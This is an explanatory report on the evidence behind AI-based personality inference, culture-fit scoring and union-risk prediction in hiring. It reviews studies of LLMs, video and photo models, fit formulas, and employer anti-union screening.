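With a repeat correlation of 0.43, about 36 of every 100 applicants would move to the other side of a median cut-off if they repeated the interview two weeks later. The correlation between students' two agreeableness scores was only 0.19 when one model scored the first interview and a model trained on different data scored the second. Someone who applied to two employers with differently trained tools could therefore get two scores that are only weakly related.

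Students who scored higher on agreeableness also reported slightly better school grades, but lower results on the maths section of the SAT, an American university admissions test. The correlations with maths results ranged from −0.12 to −0.25. If the same were true of job applicants, an employer that hired the top half on agreeableness would get recruits whose maths results averaged roughly 10 to 20 points below those of all applicants. The students' own questionnaires showed a similar pattern, so the software did not create it.

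### Language models and measured personality

Counting words is a crude way to analyse an interview, and language models might do better. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested this on 555 interviews in which American adults talked about their daily lives and recent emotional experiences. In the same session, 518 of the interviewees answered all ten questions of a Big Five questionnaire. Zhu and colleagues gave the transcripts to GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and compared the models' scores with the questionnaire results.

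The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. No model got above 0.15 for agreeableness in the main test, although GPT-4o Mini reached 0.22 in a separate test on shortened transcripts. Errors were also largest for agreeableness, where Llama's average error reached 1.7 points on a five-point scale. The models tended to overrate people, and in some tests they put nearly 300 more people in the "high" group for agreeableness than the roughly 100 who belonged there.

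The scores were nevertheless consistent. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same transcripts three times, the reliability of its agreeableness scores was 0.81. This means only that the program gives similar answers to the same text, not that an applicant would get a similar score from another interview. Hickman and colleagues measured that second kind of consistency with their 99 students. A vendor could still quote a figure like 0.81 as evidence that its tool is reliable.

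In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tried to infer personality more accurately from the same interviews. They asked GPT-4.1 Mini to reason step by step, trained other models on the interviews, and fed numerical summaries of the transcripts into a regression. No correlation reached 0.26. GPT-4.1 Mini's correlation for agreeableness was 0.13 without step-by-step reasoning.

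These results may understate what software can do now. The models are weak by the standards of late 2026, the questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and the interviewers did not design their questions to reveal personality. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, got higher correlations by asking better questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each of 33 participants, four for each Big Five trait. One conversation about agreeableness began with a question about the last time someone had asked the participant for help or a favour. The chatbot could follow up on vague answers, and a separate language model then scored all 20 transcripts together.

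The inferred scores for the five traits correlated with those from a 50-question personality test at between 0.38 and 0.58. Agreeableness had the lowest correlation, and with 33 participants its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. The average agreeableness score also differed significantly between the two methods. Participants rated the two profiles as equally accurate, but people can recognise themselves in a flattering description that would not help an employer distinguish between candidates. None of the participants was applying for a job, so they had less reason than applicants would to present themselves as helpful.

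The table collects the correlations for agreeableness. The last column shows how many people in 100 would be in the top half on one measure and the bottom half on the other, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. Chance alone would give 50.

| Source of the score | Compared with | Correlation | In different halves, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained observers (Zhang and colleagues) | Self-report | 0.25 | 42 |
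| Video model trained on observers, new questions (Hickman and colleagues) | Observers' ratings | 0.26 | 42 |
| Video model trained on self-reports, new questions (Hickman and colleagues) | Self-report | 0.09 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini reading transcripts (Zhu and colleagues) | Self-report | 0.13 | 46 |
| Guided conversations (Matšenas and colleagues) | Self-report | 0.38 | 38 |

Developers can also show a language model how people rated other interviewees. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, did this with two sets of video interviews that had different questions. For each new interviewee, their system finds the 50 people in the other set whose behaviour was most similar, then picks five with widely differing personality ratings. It gives those five examples to three language models, which each score the new person, and averages their scores.

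The examples cut the average squared error by 44% across 644 interviewees. For agreeableness, the error fell from 0.40 to 0.20, so the typical mistake shrank from about 0.63 points to 0.45 on a five-point scale. When Shan and colleagues swapped the two sets and tested only extraversion and conscientiousness, the improvement was 17%. Using a more powerful model did not make up for a lack of examples, since GPT-5 without them had an error of 0.70 for agreeableness.

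A lower error does not necessarily mean a better ranking. The examples show the models how generous the human raters were, which could correct scores that are too high for everyone without changing who ranks highest. The system also aims to match observers' ratings, so even a perfect version would reproduce the impression people make on camera.

### Résumés and online profiles

Other tools infer personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn page. Rhea, Markey and colleagues audited two of them, Humantic AI and Crystal, in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022). Humantic AI lists Apple, PayPal and McKinsey among its users, and Crystal claims that 90% of Fortune 500 companies use its products. Neither company says how much of this use is for hiring rather than other purposes, such as sales.

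Rhea and colleagues tested whether the scores stayed the same when something irrelevant changed, such as the file format of a résumé. They did not test whether the scores were accurate. They ran both versions through the tool and required the two sets of scores to correlate at 0.90 or higher on every trait, which a standard textbook calls the bare minimum for decisions about individuals. Even at 0.90, about 14 of every 100 applicants would switch sides of a cut-off at the median. A tool also failed if one version produced systematically higher scores than the other. In the table, "unstable" means that at least one trait failed.

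| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé as a PDF or as plain text | Unstable | Stable |
| LinkedIn address in the résumé or not | Not tested | Unstable |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Unstable | Unstable |
| Nothing, run again immediately | Stable | Stable |
| Nothing, run again after 31 days | Stable | Unstable |

Part of the problem with Humantic AI was how it handled LinkedIn addresses. If a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the tool permanently linked them, sometimes incorrectly. It then ignored the résumé's contents when computing the score, without telling the user. An applicant could therefore rewrite her résumé and get the same score, and if the link was wrong, the tool could score her on someone else's profile.

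The vendors may have fixed these faults since 2022. The audit's method is still useful because it needs no access to a tool's code. An employer could run the same check by submitting one résumé in two formats.

### Personality from a photograph

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2024), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues scored people's Big Five traits from a single photograph and called the result the "Photo Big 5". They used a neural network that another research team had trained on volunteers' photographs of themselves and their answers to a personality questionnaire. That team trained the first version on data from about 12,000 people and the current one on data from about 128,000. In the original tests, the photo scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at between 0.14 and 0.36, which means they accounted for about 2% to 13% of the variation between people on a given trait.

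Guenzel and colleagues applied the network to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who had completed an MBA at one of 110 American business schools. They identified the mix of the five traits associated with the highest pay in the first job after the degree, and ranked people by how closely they matched it. Men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. After controls for race, attractiveness, age, features of the photograph and business school, the gaps were 4.3% and 4.7%. By comparison, the pay gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The scores also predicted the rank of the business school and how long people stayed in their first job, although most of the variation in careers remained unexplained.

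Men with higher photo scores for agreeableness had attended higher-ranked schools, while women with higher scores had attended lower-ranked ones. Among men, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.5% more pay in a model without most of the controls. Yet in the questionnaire research by Judge, Livingston and Hurst, agreeable people earned less, particularly men. MBA graduates may differ from other workers, or the photo score may not measure what a questionnaire measures.

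A face could predict pay even if personality had nothing to do with it. Recruiters might tend to trust people with a certain kind of face and offer them better jobs. Any score that partly tracks that kind of face would then predict pay, even if these people were no more conscientious or outgoing than anyone else. An employer that hired on the score would repeat the earlier recruiters' bias.

The pay figures make this explanation more plausible. Guenzel and colleagues used a data supplier's estimates of pay, based on job title, company, location, experience and seniority, rather than actual salaries. The study therefore shows which jobs people got, and employers have usually met applicants or seen their photographs before deciding whom to hire. The study controlled for attractiveness and race, but not for whether a face looks trustworthy or submissive.

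Guenzel and colleagues give several reasons why faces and personality might be linked. Genes and hormones can affect both. Other people's reactions can also shape behaviour, and they cite research in which people stereotyped adults with "babyfaced" features as naive, warm and submissive, which often led those adults to act more agreeably. Their case is stronger because the network learned from people's descriptions of themselves, not from their pay, and because the broad results resemble those of earlier questionnaire studies. But this doesn't rule out bias, because the facial features that reveal a little about personality could also influence recruiters. The graduates in this study did not take a personality questionnaire, which could have helped separate the two explanations. If the photo score still predicted pay among graduates with the same questionnaire results, bias would be a more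 likely explanation.

In their 2024 draft, Guenzel and colleagues called the measure "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", though they also raised ethical concerns. In the 2026 abstract, they no longer recommend it for hiring and warn that its growing use in screening threatens individual autonomy and could lead to statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of a group she resembles. They told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that nobody should take the study as support for using such scores in employment decisions. Guenzel added that a score based on a face could overlook and discourage personal growth. The photo scores are hard to change, since those from LinkedIn pictures closely matched those from pictures taken about eight years earlier.

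Critics objected to the research itself. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compared it to phrenology, the discredited nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. The comparison is fair as a warning about hiring, but phrenologists had no measured correlations like those between the photo scores and the questionnaires. Those correlations are real but far too weak to judge an individual by.

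### Agreement with a questionnaire and performance at work

None of these studies followed applicants into a job and measured how well they worked. Most tested convergent validity, or how closely the inferred traits matched questionnaire scores. Even a close match does little to help an employer predict job performance if the questionnaire itself predicts it poorly.

If a score predicts performance only through the trait it is meant to measure, multiplying its correlation with the questionnaire by the questionnaire's own predictive validity gives a rough estimate of the score's predictive validity. Sackett and colleagues put the questionnaire's validity for agreeableness at 0.10, so the guided conversations would have a predictive validity of about 0.04 (0.38 × 0.10), and GPT-4.1 Mini's scores from the interview transcripts about 0.01. On Schmidt and Hunter's figures for a $40,000 job, an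 employer that hired the top-scoring half of applicants would gain about $500 per hire per year from the conversations, $170 from the transcripts and $1,300 from the questionnaire.

If agreeableness correlates with obedience at 0.26, as it did in the Paris game show study, software that measures agreeableness badly is also poor at selecting obedient people. Hiring the half of applicants who scored highest on agreeableness in the guided conversations would raise average obedience by about 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 using the questionnaire.

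This assumption may be wrong. Observers may notice useful qualities that people do not report about themselves, so software trained on observers' ratings could predict performance better than the calculation suggests. The software could also detect deference from how an applicant talks about past managers, and so select for compliance more strongly than the calculation suggests. Only a study comparing scores with later behaviour could show whether either happens.

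Some developers train software to score job competencies instead of personality. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* notes that little published research examines how well this works. A developer could also train a program directly on current employees' performance ratings, but Hickman and colleagues warn that the program would inherit any bias in those ratings. If the ratings were biased against employees who raise objections, the program could learn to reject applicants who talk like them, and the employer would see only a prediction of poor performance.

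## Culture fit: matching applicants to the people already there

Culture fit, which psychologists usually call person–organisation fit, is the judged match between a person's values or style and those of an organisation. Unlike a typical personality test, which compares an applicant with the general population, a culture-fit score compares her with one organisation. The same answers can therefore help her at one company and count against her at another.

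Recruiters use "culture fit" for several kinds of match. A charity is matching values when it wants staff who care more about its cause than about pay. A sales manager is matching personality when choosing another talkative person for the team. A law partner is matching background or taste when warming to an applicant because they both row. An applicant who shares all the firm's values might still lose the job for being quiet or for not rowing.

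Hiring for fit differs from hiring for conformity because someone who already agrees with her colleagues doesn't have to change her mind to get along with them. She may still dissent less because she has less to object to, which would make the workforce quieter as a by-product. How far this happens depends on what the organisation values.

### Comparing two rankings

The best-known measure of shared values is the Organizational Culture Profile, which O'Reilly, Chatman and Caldwell published in 1991. Appalachian State University's *Organizational Culture Profile* lists 40 value statements, among them "Being rule oriented", "Autonomy" and "Confronting conflict directly". *Fitting In or Standing Out?* (Goldberg, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. Each respondent ranks the values, and so do well-informed members of the organisation, whose average ranking represents its culture.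 A respondent's fit is the correlation between their own ranking and that average.

Five statements are enough to show the arithmetic. With no ties, the correlation between two rankings is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks for a statement and n is the number of statements.

| Value | Organisation's rank | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being team oriented | 1 | 2 | 4 |
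| Being rule oriented | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Paying attention to detail | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Confronting conflict directly | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Fit (r)** | | **0.8** | **−0.9** |

This organisation would prefer applicant A, who ranks rules first and open conflict near the bottom. An organisation with exactly opposite priorities would score A at −0.8 and B at 0.9. So the method favours compliant people only where the insiders who define the culture rank rules and harmony highly.

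Goldberg and colleagues object that such rankings record the values people profess, which may differ from the ones that guide their behaviour. They cite a study of an organisation that prized collaboration, where whether employees described themselves as collaborative was unrelated to the working relationships they formed. They also point out that a few senior people often choose the categories, and that a large organisation may have several cultures.

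### Closeness to a staff profile

Software can make a similar comparison using personality scores. The employer asks its current staff, or only its top performers, to take a test. The program averages their results into a profile, measures how far each applicant is from it, and ranks the closest applicants first. One simple measure is the straight-line distance:

d = √((a₁ − p₁)² + (a₂ − p₂)² + (a₃ − p₃)²)

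Here each a is the applicant's score on a trait and each p is the staff average. Suppose the test uses a nine-point scale and the employer wants as much drive and orderliness as possible. The greatest possible distance from the profile below is 8.66, so the program can convert a distance d into a percentage match, 100 × (1 − d/8.66).

| | Drive | Structure | Assertiveness | Distance | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
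| Staff average | 6 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Strong, unusual candidate | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5.39 | 38% |
| Average, typical candidate | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.41 | 84% |

The typical candidate has less drive and is less organised than the average employee, yet scores much higher than the strong candidate. The program penalises the strong candidate for being better than the staff on these two traits and more outspoken on the third. A more careful developer could stop deducting points for extra drive and organisation. The strong candidate's match would then rise to 54%, still far below the typical candidate's, and her outspokenness would account for the whole gap.

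Using top performers does not solve this. If a company's best and worst salespeople both average 4 for Assertiveness, the trait doesn't distinguish them, but a profile built only from the best would still mark down an applicant who scored 8. The employer has to test its weaker staff too and check which traits differ between the groups.

Vendors such as Aon disclose little about how they calculate fit. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by the developers of the commercial product Match Score, describes a model trained on "real-world hiring data" with safeguards against racial and gender bias. Match Score rates how well a résumé suits a position, rather than how well the applicant would fit in with current employees. An employer considering a fit score should ask which kind of fit it measures.

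### What fit predicts

Two large reviews pooled the research on person–organisation fit. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) drew on 172 studies of fit with jobs, organisations, work groups and supervisors. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) examined whether employers should use fit to decide whom to hire. In the table, a positive figure means that people who fit better had more of the outcome.

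| Outcome | Kristof-Brown and colleagues | Arthur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Intention to stay | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Actually staying | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Overall job performance | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Performance of assigned tasks | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Helping colleagues and similar extras | 0.27 | 0.22 |

People who fit in are happier, more committed and less inclined to leave, but only slightly better at their jobs. An employer that hired the better-fitting half of applicants would raise average satisfaction by about 0.29 to 0.35 standard deviations, but performance by only 0.06 to 0.12. On Schmidt and Hunter's figures for a $40,000 job, the performance gain is worth about $900 to $1,900 per hire per year, in the same range as the gain from using a general questionnaire on agreeableness.

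A real test would probably do worse than this, because both reviews estimated what the correlations would be if fit and performance were measured without error. But every study of job performance that Arthur and colleagues found used current employees, who probably vary less in fit than applicants do, and this could make fit look less useful than it is. Arthur and colleagues advise employers against hiring on fit unless they have shown that it predicts something relevant in their own workplace.

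Much of the apparent benefit also depends on who does the rating. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between fit and an employee's helpfulness when the same person reported both, but only 0.06 when different people reported each. A manager who feels that an employee belongs may rate everything about him more kindly.

Shared values correlated with job satisfaction at 0.51 and similar personality at 0.08, although the personality figure comes from five studies with 548 people. Software that compares personality profiles therefore uses the kind of fit with the weakest support.

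In studies that looked at each direction of misfit separately, satisfaction and commitment dropped sharply when people wanted more of something than the organisation offered, but hardly at all when it offered more than they wanted. Someone who craves autonomy will be unhappy in a rigid office, while someone indifferent to it will manage in a free one. A formula that squares the difference between what people want and what the organisation offers wrongly treats these two cases as equal misfits.

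### How recruiters judge fit

Recruiters rely on their own impressions of fit far more than on any calculation. In Kristof-Brown and colleagues' review, recruiters' perceptions of fit correlated at 0.50 with job offers, while fit calculated by comparing separate descriptions of the applicant and the organisation correlated at only 0.03.

Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, examined what culture fit meant in hiring at elite American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms. She interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at these firms and spent nine months in the recruiting department of one. More than half of the evaluators called fit their most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. By fit they usually meant similar hobbies, background and manner. Rivera distinguishes these "play styles" from the work styles that management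 researchers mean by fit.

About four-fifths of them used some version of what one banker called the "stranded in the airport test", asking whether they would enjoy being stuck with the candidate during a delay. The results could be arbitrary. Rivera showed recruiters a mock résumé for a law student named Blake, who rowed and played lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a self-described "rough and tumble" law firm rejected him because of his sports, while one at a more genteel bank picked him for the same reason. At the firm where Rivera did her fieldwork, one candidate did well on the business problem in his interview, but a manager argued that he was too interested in eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film, and the firm did not call him back.

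Evaluators said they cared about fit because they worked more than 65 hours a week, often while travelling, and wanted company they would enjoy. They also thought training could supply most of the skills the job required. Firms made fit an official criterion mainly to keep people, since most recruits left within four years. Research on turnover offers some support for this, but it mostly concerns shared values and provides no evidence that shared hobbies, such as squash, keep people in a job.

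The study covers a small and unusual set of employers, whose applicants had already passed a screen for prestigious universities and good grades. It also shows selection for similarity, which differs from selection for obedience, since people who share an interest such as rowing can still disagree. The clearest example of compliance in the study was an evaluator, a consultant who told Rivera that fit should not count at all but that she used it because her firm wanted her to.

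If the bank's choices became training data for a program, "lacrosse" could raise an applicant's score without anyone having decided that it should.

### Language models as judges of fit

A language model can judge an applicant without a particular firm's past decisions, but it may favour certain traits regardless of the firm. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) tested models on a personality questionnaire for hiring software engineers, in the roles of both job seeker and HR manager. The models' choices differed markedly from those of humans. They tended to pick the traits of a generic "ideal worker" and overlook what the particular company needed. This is a serious fault when judging fit, which is by definition specific to one organisation. The experiment used one questionnaire and ran each model only once, and newer models or better instructions might produce better results.

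*AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes automated culture-fit evaluation as "scientifically and ethically fraught" and reviews related tests. In one, Hoffmann and colleagues found that language models mostly weighed sensible signals, but could apply different rules to the same attribute depending on the applicant's demographic group. In another, Kim and colleagues found a halo effect in models that process images or sound as well as text, with irrelevant context influencing ratings of several separate skills. Rivera's evaluators treated fit and client skills as separate questions, whereas a model with a halo effect could rate an applicant higher on both because of a likeable manner.

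### Fit in employees' e-mails

Goldberg and colleagues measured fit without asking anyone about it. They obtained about 10.25 million e-mails that 601 employees of an American technology company had exchanged between 2009 and 2014. A program sorted the words into established categories, such as anxiety or leisure, and compared the mix in the e-mails each employee sent in a month with the mix in those she received:

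fit = −ln(½ Σ O ln(O/M) + ½ Σ I ln(I/M))

O is the share of each category in her outgoing mail, I is its share in her incoming mail, and M is the average of the two. The part in brackets is zero if O and I are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose there were only two categories and her colleagues' e-mails to her were split evenly between them. Her fit would be about 5.3 if her own e-mails were split 60 to 40, and about 2.3 if they were split 90 to 10.

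Employees whose language matched their colleagues' were less likely to be forced out and more likely to get a good rating from their manager. The benefit depended on who they knew. Fitting in helped people whose contacts were spread across separate groups, while people who wrote differently did better if their contacts all knew each other. Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the example of an employee who wears bow ties to the office and needs a close-knit group of colleagues to succeed.

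Both measures of success depend on the opinions of other people, who may penalise dissent. An employee who often writes to object could use more negative words than she receives, and so get a low fit score as well as a poor rating. The e-mails come from current employees, and an applicant has no such record to score.

*Enculturation Trajectories* used e-mails from a mid-sized technology firm to follow employees over time. It found that those who quickly adapted their language after joining were less likely to be forced out, but no less likely to leave by choice. Haas Alumni (2017), writing about this line of research, suggested that employers screen for "enculturability", the capacity to adapt to a culture, instead of fit. This would admit people from more varied backgrounds. It would also select much more directly for conformity, because it would reward people for changing to resemble the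 group, whereas a fit score rewards those who already resemble it.

### The employers' case and "culture add"

Employers have better arguments for fit than the airport test. Goldberg and colleagues summarise research suggesting that people who have absorbed an organisation's norms need less formal control, coordinate more easily and feel more committed to its success. Arthur and colleagues note that some advocates of hiring for fit expect the benefits to appear in the performance of the whole organisation. If they are right, correlations with individual performance leave out much of the value of fit. Goldberg and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Sørensen in which companies with strong cultures performed better in stable industries. The limit to stable industries is important because agreement can also leave an organisation unable to notice its mistakes.

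Applicants look for fit as well. In interviews for *Constructive Patterns for Human-Centered Tech Hiring* (2026), one candidate described searching job advertisements for hints about a company's atmosphere. An employer can help by describing its culture honestly and letting applicants decide for themselves. The US Office of Personnel Management explains in *Job-Fit Measures* that employers typically give fit measures before other tests so that applicants can drop out if the job doesn't suit them. It says research on using these measures to screen people out is "still in its infancy". Letting applicants choose keeps most of the benefit for satisfaction, and an applicant who expects to disagree with her colleagues can still join.

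Other employers say they want "culture add", meaning people who bring something the current staff lack. The closest idea in the research is complementary fit, which QIC-WD's *Employee Fit* illustrates with a new employee who has a skill her co-workers lack. In the three-trait example, a company that decided its staff were too reluctant to speak up would rank the outspoken candidate first.

There is little evidence for culture add. Most studies of complementary fit with an organisation examine whether the organisation meets the employee's needs. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found only one study of whether the employee met the organisation's needs, which was too few to analyse. A company also needs to define culture add before interviews begin. If it records that it lacks people who challenge plans, it can look for them and later check whether they helped. Without a definition, interviewers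 can go on hiring people whose company they enjoy and call them an "add".

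## Predicting who will organise or complain at work

Hiring for fit can reduce dissent as a by-product, but some employers and consultants have aimed at dissent directly by trying to identify people likely to support a union. An employee who persuades her colleagues to demand more staff can cost the employer far more than one who complains alone.

When the journalist Barbara Ehrenreich applied for a housecleaning job while researching her 2001 book *Nickel and Dimed*, she took a personality test with a question about whether management and employees would "always be in conflict" because their goals differ. Nathan Newman, who teaches at the City University of New York, recounts this in *How Workers Really Get Canceled on the Job* (2021), where he argues that rooting out dissent is the "primary goal" of hiring algorithms. Some employers have certainly had that goal, but there is much less evidence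 for Newman's broader claim about modern hiring tests in general.

### From blacklists to attitude surveys

In the early 1930s, many American companies refused to hire workers who had belonged to a union, and often made new employees sign a promise never to join one. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 made it illegal to turn people away for supporting a union. Employers then spent decades developing subtler methods, as Bashor recounts in *Algorithmic Union Busting* (2025).

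Employers have used personality tests to predict who would join a union. According to Newman, the early tests drew on tools for screening recruits in the First World War and reflected a belief that people joined unions because of "mental disintegration". They did not work well, and employers lost interest. Nathan Shefferman, who handled union avoidance for the retailer Sears, later built a consulting firm around surveys meant to reveal applicants' union sympathies.

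Charles Hughes, who had worked in labour relations at Texas Instruments and IBM, founded the Center for Values Research in 1974 to help organisations "that choose to be union free". Newman writes that Hughes trained more than 27,000 managers to use his Employee Attitude Surveys to screen out likely union members. Their name suggests that companies also gave the surveys to existing staff, and Newman does not say how many of the managers used them on applicants. Hughes boasted that no union-free client of his had ever become unionised, but companies that hire such a consultant probably fight unions in other ways too, so this doesn't show that the surveys worked.

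Newman reports that management consultants at a 1979 congressional hearing said they told clients to avoid people who belonged to too many outside clubs, were the youngest in their family or said they loved a challenge. The hearing was probably among the sessions published in the House Subcommittee on Labor-Management Relations' *Pressures in today's workplace* (1980). Running a club might show that someone can organise other people, but the relevance of being the youngest child is less clear. Newman cites no evidence that any of these traits predicted union support.

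In *Selling Women Short* (2005), the journalist Liza Featherstone reported that Walmart used personality tests to screen out union sympathisers. She also found a store handbook that advised avoiding "cause-oriented associates", such as people who had taken part in political demonstrations in high school. Bashor adds that the handbook warned managers about overqualified applicants who had earned much more elsewhere.

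If Newman describes them correctly, Shefferman and Hughes are examples of screening openly aimed at dissent. Newman is the main source for the history before Walmart, and Bashor relies on Newman's earlier law review article for the same period. The Walmart handbook is stronger evidence because it is an employer's own instruction about whom not to hire. It shows whom one store wanted to avoid hiring, but not whether Walmart's personality test could identify those people.

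### Scoring stores and employees

In 2020 Business Insider reported on internal documents about Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon had bought three years earlier. The company was using a "heat map" to rank its stores by their risk of unionising. Mignucci (2025), in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, quotes some of the more than two dozen inputs:

- employee loyalty
- staff turnover
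- racial diversity
- calls to a human resources tip line
- distance from a union office
- violations recorded by the federal workplace safety agency.

The heat map scores stores rather than individuals, but it is a clear case of an employer estimating the risk of dissent. Some of its inputs, such as safety violations, are things employees might reasonably complain about. A manager who saw a high score could fix the problems or prepare to fight a union. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, suggest that Amazon could also speed up turnover so that organisers never build a base, or improve conditions until the risk has passed. They do not show that Amazon has done either in response to the map.

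It is also unclear how well the map worked. By early 2025 only one Whole Foods store had voted for a union. One case is too few to test the map's predictions, and it cannot show whether the company's use of the map prevented other votes.

Consultants and software companies sell similar predictions. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji describe several in *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), a white paper from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, two advocacy groups. IRI Consultants compiled files on hospital employees' temperament, finances, health, family background and union activity, and used them to score how likely each person was to organise or vote for a union. Perceptyx, which sells employee survey software, combines survey answers with data such as productivity, sales and ethnicity to predict which sites, teams and individuals are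 likely to organise.

Newman calls such products "union vulnerability indexes" and says that 30% of the Fortune 100 use Perceptyx. Some of those companies may want it only for ordinary staff surveys. Software is attractive partly because consultants are expensive. The Iowa hospital UnityPoint spent between $20,600 and $34,000 a day on consultants during a recent union campaign.

Reiber and colleagues treat this kind of prediction as one of several tactics. They collected 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and sorted the ways technology is used against organisers into four groups.

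| Tactic | What the employer does | Example | Instances found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Tracks employees or predicts their behaviour | Monitoring private Facebook groups | 33 |
| Spacing | Keeps employees from talking to each other | Using scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores | 19 |
| Screaming | Floods employees with anti-union messages | Sending warnings through the app employees need for work | 24 |
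| Scabbing | Replaces union labour | Covering for strikers with gig workers | 19 |

The counts show that employers used each tactic but not how common it is, because Reiber and colleagues picked campaigns where earlier reporting had identified a role for technology. They also chose to leave out employers' statements, and Reiber helped organise the Boston University campaign. More importantly for hiring, all four tactics concern an existing workforce or its replacement during a dispute, and none involves testing applicants for union sympathy.

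The evidence on applicants is older or more indirect. Frerick and colleagues mention a HireRight product that mined social media to predict whether a job applicant would become a whistleblower. This would be a direct screen for dissent, but they cite a 2023 journal article for the claim and do not say who bought the product or whether it worked.

| Practice | Who gets a score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
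| Hughes's attitude surveys | Applicants, probably also employees | Hughes's claims, as reported by Newman |
| Walmart's advice to managers | Applicants, though the advice involves no score | A store handbook quoted by Featherstone |
| HireRight's whistleblower prediction | Applicants | A second-hand account in Frerick and colleagues |
| Whole Foods heat map | Stores | Internal documents reported by Business Insider |
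| IRI's files | Hospital employees | A Vice report, cited by Frerick and colleagues |
| Perceptyx's predictions | Sites, teams and employees | Press reports and the company's own publicity |

### Can a personality test detect union supporters?

Newman's case against hiring tests depends on the claims that the tests can detect union sympathy, that employers use them to do so, and that this lowers everyone's pay.

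Personality seems to have some connection with union activity. *The "Big 5" Personality Traits and Union Membership* (Lucifora and Sturaro, 2020) examined how the tendency to join a union differs with people's traits. In surveys of workers, extraverts have been more willing to take part in union activity and conscientious people less willing. Agreeableness is harder to interpret. Among union members in the Indian state of Kerala, the more agreeable ones were also more inclined to strike, which makes sense if agreeable people go along with their colleagues. An employer that selected for agreeableness could end up with people who comply with managers but also join strikes when their co-workers do.

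Questions about attitudes are probably a better guide than questions about traits. In *Some Psychological Determinants of Broad Union Attitudes*, McAleese and Day ran three studies with 1,756 people in the United States and Canada. They tested political orientation, prejudice against union members, knowledge of unions, and beliefs about merit and social mobility as predictors. Ehrenreich's question about conflict with management is much closer to these predictors than to a question about being cheerful or organised.

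None of this research tracks whether people who took a commercial hiring test later support a union. Without such a study, nobody can say how well the tests detect union supporters.

Even a weak test could be useful to an employer, because a union needs a majority of the votes. Suppose half of applicants would vote for a union, which is close to the share of American workers who say they would, and an employer hires the 100 highest scorers from 200 applicants. If test scores correlate at −0.10 with union support, and both follow a normal distribution, about 47 of the 100 recruits would support a union. If the correlation is −0.30, about 40 would.

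If everyone voted independently, the union's chance of winning would be 46% without the test, 23% with the weaker correlation and 2% with the stronger one. Colleagues influence each other's votes, so the real effect would be smaller. But a test that is nearly useless for judging one applicant could still change the result of a close election.

### Do employers use the tests for this?

Newman bases his argument about employers' motives partly on history and partly on how poorly the tests work. He notes that personality tests barely predict job performance and that employees have become no more satisfied as testing has spread, so he suspects that employers have another reason for using them. But even a weak test can save a large employer more than it costs, which is reason enough to buy it for a company that has never thought about unions.

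Vendors say instead that the tests match people with suitable jobs, reduce turnover or, in Aon's case, identify future top performers. Some of the marketing that Newman quotes is closer to his claim. An advertisement for a test aimed at nurses and other professionals listed a "focus on pay, benefits, and status" as undesirable and a "focus on enjoyment of the job" as desirable. Neil Kokemuller, a consultant, recommended screening to avoid disgruntled workers who might persuade others that the company is unfair. Neither mentions unions, but a test that did what they describe would probably exclude many potential organisers.

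Employers may also want agreeable staff for reasons unrelated to stopping a union. Pfeifer and colleagues argue that firms that already have employee representation have more reason to screen applicants carefully, because conflicts with uncooperative employees cost them more. They suggest these firms may look for agreeableness in particular.

Field experiments test more directly whether employers avoid union supporters. In *Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat*, Nuess (2023) sent 13,000 fictitious job applications to German employers. Applicants whose CVs mentioned union membership were 15% less likely to be invited to interview than other applicants. The gap was widest in large firms and in sectors with many union members.

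Kreisberg and Wilmers (2022), in *Blacklist or Short List*, ran the first experiment of this kind in the United States. They point out that most evidence of anti-union discrimination there comes from how employers react to organising campaigns, which are rare. So they answered advertisements for entry-level jobs with hundreds of résumés, some of which indicated support for unions. Employers did not discriminate against the union supporters (Harvard Pop Center, *Novel audit study finds that employers did not discriminate against job applicants*, 2021).

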